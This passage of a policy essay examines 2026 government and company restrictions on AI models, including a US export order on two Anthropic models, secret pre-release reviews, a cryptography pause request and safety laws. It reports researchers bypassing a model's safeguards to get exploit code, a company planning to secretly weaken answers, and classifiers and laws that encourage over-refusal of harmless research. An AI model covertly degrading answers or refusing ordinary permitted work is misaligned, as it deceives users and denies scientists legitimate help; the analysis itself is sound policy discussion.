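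*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) is an example of research that restrictions make harder to check. Its purpose appears to be defensive, but the researchers keep the code and data private for biosecurity reasons and offer access on reasonable request, subject to review. Someone who doubts the results has to ask the people who produced them for access. For a study in *Science* of weaknesses in DNA-order screening, Microsoft worked with an outside body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, on tiered access to the sensitive material. This arrangement is better because a critic is more likely to get a fair hearing from a third party than from the researchers being criticised.

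The secure environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose could preserve much of this checking if reviewers and rival groups can get access. They would also keep the data in one place and record every analysis, which many laboratories do not do now. Bloomfield and colleagues add that controlling the data needed to restore a dangerous ability would make it safer to release models openly. That is plausible for new kinds of functional data, but not for abilities that people can restore with sequences already in public databases.

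Scientists in poorer countries have more to lose from these restrictions. A laboratory could sequence a virus from an outbreak in its own country, share the data, and later fail the checks for access to a model trained on that data. Secure computing is also expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories can use, but they don't say who would pay for laboratories abroad. Trump and colleagues warn that limiting early access to a few companies and national partners would start to look like "a scientific hierarchy". They want trust to depend on people's role, competence and accountability, and they say scientists in the regions most likely to suffer from an outbreak could qualify.

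Restricting new data at levels 3 and 4 seems worth trying, if the deadlines and appeals work as promised. It would affect a fairly small number of virologists and could keep information out of models that nobody can recall after release. Checks on everyone who downloads a general protein model would burden far more people and stop very little, because copies already exist. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses that need testing, and the most useful test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without each kind of data. If leaving out a level 2 dataset made no difference to a model's dangerous abilities, there would be no reason to restrict that dataset.

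## What governments have decided

Neither the United States nor the European Union has published a list of research questions that AI models must refuse. The US government has decided who may use certain models, and it has privately asked companies to stop work on one subject, cryptography. Laws in Europe, California and New York mostly require companies to explain restrictions they chose themselves. An order restricting who may use a model can cut off virologists because of their nationality, whatever they ask. Disclosure laws don't lift any restrictions, and at most let virologists read the policies behind them.

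### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, regardless of what they wanted to ask. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

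Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That risk was also the stated reason for the order, according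 to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

Both grounds were new. The department had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology. In advisory opinions since 2009, it had told companies that letting someone use software over the internet isn't an export if the person receives neither the technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown notes that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian biologist and a Russian officer.

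A customer with employees in Canada sued to set aside the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The 2018 act exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so challengers mostly have to show that the department broke the Constitution or went beyond the statute. The department withdrew the order within three weeks, which left the customer little to ask the court for, and a court may not be able to rule until the next order.

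The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

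If those tests are right, the bypass gave a foreign spy almost no extra help and the order prevented very little. The tests come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion, but the government hasn't published any evidence against it. An 18-day suspension is harder to defend than one of a few days would have been, while officials checked whether the bypass went further.

### How the order ended

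Lutnick first loosened the order on June 26, in a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter didn't exempt anyone from the rule on Fable 5. On June 30, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The public got the heavily guarded Fable 5 back the next day, several days after a chosen set of US organisations had regained Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

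On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced commitments to give designated government agencies early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for their tests. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. The rating depends on how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion.

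Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier while working closely with the government. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The company admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

An order about foreigners led to a tighter restriction on a topic for users of every nationality. No official is known to have asked for a particular rate of false positives. But a company whose main product is off the market has a strong reason to accept many false positives to get it back on sale, and these errors hinder programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

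### Reviews before release

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a review of new models. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, then design a framework through which developers could voluntarily submit unreleased models. A clause in the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, such licensing would have needed a basis in law anyway.

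Companies soon had reason to doubt how voluntary the arrangement was. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

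That left-leaning think tank calls the result licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same view in June. A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models (summarized in Greek in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*). The official may be right about the formal position, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its newest models, so it had good reason not to treat a request as purely voluntary.

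The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, says the framework covers closed models, exempts open-source ones, and limits a company's internal use of a new model during a 30-day review. The large companies have read the rules, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

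The reviews appear to have had an effect. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the National Security Agency's role to a secret regulatory regime. When Anthropic planned to weaken answers secretly, scientists objected that they couldn't tell a restriction from a mistake. Secret government reviews create a similar problem at an earlier stage, because outsiders can't tell whether a company held back a model or an ability by its own choice.

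### Who receives the strongest biology models

The June order was about software vulnerabilities, but it also cut off the models' help with biology, because a licence for a whole model can't separate one subject from another. The same problem arose when the government began restoring access. Anthropic describes the organisations approved on June 26 as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". That group makes sense for defending computer networks, but it leaves out most vaccine laboratories.

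The US government has since taken a more specific role in biology. It reviews Anthropic's High-risk Use grants and can narrow the group of biologists who get the most sensitive help from the company's strongest model. It can therefore turn down a foreign virologist who has satisfied Anthropic. Neither the company nor the government appears to have published the criteria for that review.

According to Reporter.gr's summary of CNBC's reporting, the new framework could let the White House approve which companies get the most advanced models before their general release. The programmes it mentions, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, are for cybersecurity. Nothing public shows that the government plans to approve every biologist's access. OpenAI apparently decided on its own to offer GPT-Rosalind only to US organisations at launch.

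The United States already controls access to dangerous pathogens more openly. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government publishes a list of controlled germs and toxins, laboratories register, and the people who handle the listed germs and toxins pass a security check, with a right to appeal if they fail. The programme covers a few hundred laboratories, so it would be hard to copy for ordinary questions from millions of chatbot users. High-risk access to AI models is probably granted to few enough users for the comparison to hold, and the programme is good evidence that a security check can have published rules and an appeal.

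### The request to pause cryptography research

The US government has asked AI companies to pause work on a specific topic, mathematics that could help break encryption. Over the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on it. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked for the pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

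The New York Times identified the NSA as the agency behind the request and reported that the NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. Unlike the export order, this was only a request, so there is no published legal basis and nothing for a court to overturn. Under the voluntary review scheme of the 1980s, authors who disagreed with the NSA could at least go to a committee.

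In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

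As a concession to secrecy, the companies restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. But they neither acknowledged a request to pause nor said that they had paused. They defended testing models for such abilities before release, and cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

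The companies also promised stronger safeguards to prevent their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may affect outside scientists more than a pause would. Academic cryptographers test whether encryption is safe by attacking it, so nearly all of their work resembles what the companies want to block. The statement didn't mention an exemption for them.

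*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing discoveries, particularly when defenders need time to repair a system, but opposes slowing discovery itself for two reasons. People can trust an encryption method only after many independent experts have tried to break it, and nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but neither reason depends on that.

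The timing also favours research. In a post quoted by Willison (2026) in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its older cryptographic methods. Finding a flaw in a new standard is much less disruptive before billions of devices depend on it.

Goldwasser's argument is stronger against a long halt than a short one. If a foreign group were a year behind, and the most important systems could switch to new encryption within that year, a pause might do little harm. Theft is also a separate danger, because someone who could never have found an attack can still steal a file that describes it. That is a good reason to tighten security and keep the details to a small group, which the companies say they have done.

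Pausing the research would have done the most damage before the companies found anything. Their work allowed the NSA to warn the public in early December to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, and led OpenAI and Anthropic to bring forward their own move to the first half of 2027. A pause after that warning would do less damage, but it would still delay researchers in learning whether the replacements also have flaws.

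### What safety laws require

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

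The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send their framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They must publish summaries of these documents only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

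The code therefore requires companies to consider biological risks without specifying which questions to block. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, limiting access to vetted users, and training a model to refuse some requests or give unhelpful responses. It contains no general requirement to tell users when a response is intentionally unhelpful. The AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, so it probably doesn't cover many biological design tools made by universities.

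California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The catastrophic risks covered by the law include expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

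Two details of SB 53 matter to scientists. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from sources other than AI models. This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift. The law also requires a developer releasing a new model to publish any generally applicable restrictions on its use and provide a way for people to contact the developer. A company could meet the publication requirement with one sentence about biology. It doesn't have to report how often its classifier blocks harmless research or reply to a biologist who writes in.

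New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its amended version closely follows the California law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

All these laws focus on the danger of AI answering too much. A company that blocks every virology question can easily comply, provided it describes its risk management honestly. The laws also use training compute as a rough measure of danger, so a capable model trained with less computing power can be exempt from some of the duties.

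### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would restrict which technologies can be exported and where, but not what questions people can ask. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not using it through a website, app or programming interface. The US order, by contrast, treated remote use as an export.

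The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. A laboratory in Europe that runs a downloaded Chinese model could therefore keep using it. The effect on future models depends on how easily developers get those licences. If China began refusing them, scientists blocked by American companies would gradually lose their best alternative, and those companies' restrictions would become more effective and more harmful to research. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

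### Whether a refused researcher has any rights

No jurisdiction appears to give researchers a specific right to notice, reasons or an appeal when an AI company refuses to help, though some general laws come close to doing so.

- The EU's data protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. One blocked question would hardly qualify, although closing the account of a scientist who depends on it might.
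- The EU's Digital Services Act makes hosting services, such as social networks, give reasons when they remove a user's material or suspend an account. It is unsettled how far this applies to a chatbot, and a model that declines to write something hasn't removed anything.
- The AI Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, for example in hiring or lending. Declining to explain a laboratory method isn't one of them.
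- China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services open to the public to run a complaints channel, publish its procedure and deadlines, and tell people the result. This is the nearest thing to an appeal, but it doesn't entitle anyone to an answer from the model.

American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, but companies generally have no duty to discuss a virus. Secretly weakened answers would therefore be much easier to challenge than an open refusal. However, Anthropic had disclosed in its system card that it planned to weaken answers, and a court might consider that enough warning.

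### Accountability and reach

| Power | What it selects | How someone can contest it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order, June 2026 | Users, by nationality | A licence application or a narrow court challenge | Aimed at foreigners; in practice every user of two models |
| US review before release | When a model comes out, and sometimes who gets it first | No published procedure | Closed US models; open-source ones reportedly exempt |
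| US cryptography request | A topic | The company can decline | A few US companies |
| EU AI Act and code | Neither; companies assess and explain | Companies can challenge fines in court | General-purpose models offered in the EU |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Neither; companies explain and report | Companies can defend themselves in court | Large developers operating in each state |
| China's draft controls | Technologies, and where they may go | A licence application | Exports from China, but not remote use |
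| Company discretion | Topics and users | A feedback or appeal form, where one exists | The company's own hosted models, wherever it offers them |

The most forceful US decisions in these cases were also the hardest to inspect, even though voters and courts in principle make governments more accountable than companies. A user whose biology question triggers a fallback on Fable 5 sees a notice, while the public knows of the rejected models only through the press. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, whichever law the president uses. Disclosure and review would also help the government, since a published reason would make it easier to show that the June order was about security and not about its long-running dispute with Anthropic over military contracts.

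Governments have a clearer advantage in that they can bind every company under their jurisdiction, but the June order covered only two models from one company. Others that could reportedly do the same thing stayed online. The order also affected scientists outside the United States who have no vote there, such as researchers in Canada, who had no more say in Lutnick's decision than in Anthropic's.
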